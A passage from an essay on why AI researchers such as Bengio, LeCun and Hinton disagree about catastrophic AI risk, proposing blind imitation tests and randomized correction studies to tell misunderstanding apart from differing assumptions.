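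Bengio's estimate of the risk may not have had to rise very far. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. By that standard, someone whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 2% would have good reason to start campaigning while still expecting things to turn out well.

LeCun knew the same arguments as Hinton and watched the same progress. He told The Hub that the advances behind ChatGPT were two or three years old and "not particularly surprising" to researchers. He thought Hinton had become worried after deciding that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. LeCun said that "some of us have been thinking about this for a long time" and had reached a different opinion. This supports the view that they differ in their assumptions, because the earlier arrival of human-level AI is alarming if you doubt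 that people will control it, but LeCun expected engineers to make it safe.

Yet LeCun still misread the worried side. Asked in the same interview why he disagreed, he rejected the idea that "if the system is intelligent necessarily it will dominate". Russell's argument had never depended on that idea, and LeCun had restated the argument correctly in 2019. Correcting the misreading would have improved the debate but probably would not have changed his conclusion, which also rested on his confidence in gradual testing.

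### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could improve on the institute's survey with a blind test. Each participant would write a short, anonymous case for each side. Worried judges would then try to identify the worried cases written by sceptics, and sceptical judges would try to identify the sceptical cases written by worried participants. If the judges did no better than chance, the writers could state the opposing view as well as the people who hold it. Shapira practised this skill before debating Hanson, but nobody tested him blind.

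Comparing people who can imitate the other side with people who can't would not be enough, because those who already half agree with it may find it easier to imitate. Field's correlation has the same problem. Researchers should instead choose half of the participants at random, show them where they misstated the other side, and let them try again until its members are satisfied. All participants would estimate the risk before, after, and again some months later, using the same date and the same definition of catastrophe. If misunderstanding is the main cause of the disagreement, the corrected half should end up much closer to their opponents than the others do.

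Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding of an argument than the ability to summarise it, and that reaching it may take longer than two months. This is plausible, since Bengio took years. But anyone who uses this possibility to explain away a failure to converge should say beforehand how to recognise such understanding without looking at the person's estimate of the risk. Otherwise, each side can treat the other's continued disagreement as proof that it has not understood.

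Studies of other sciences suggest how much agreement to expect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, often that they had learned when each theory holds. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the people arguing about AI in 2023 had mostly each other's opinions to consider, and much of the evidence they said they wanted did not yet exist.
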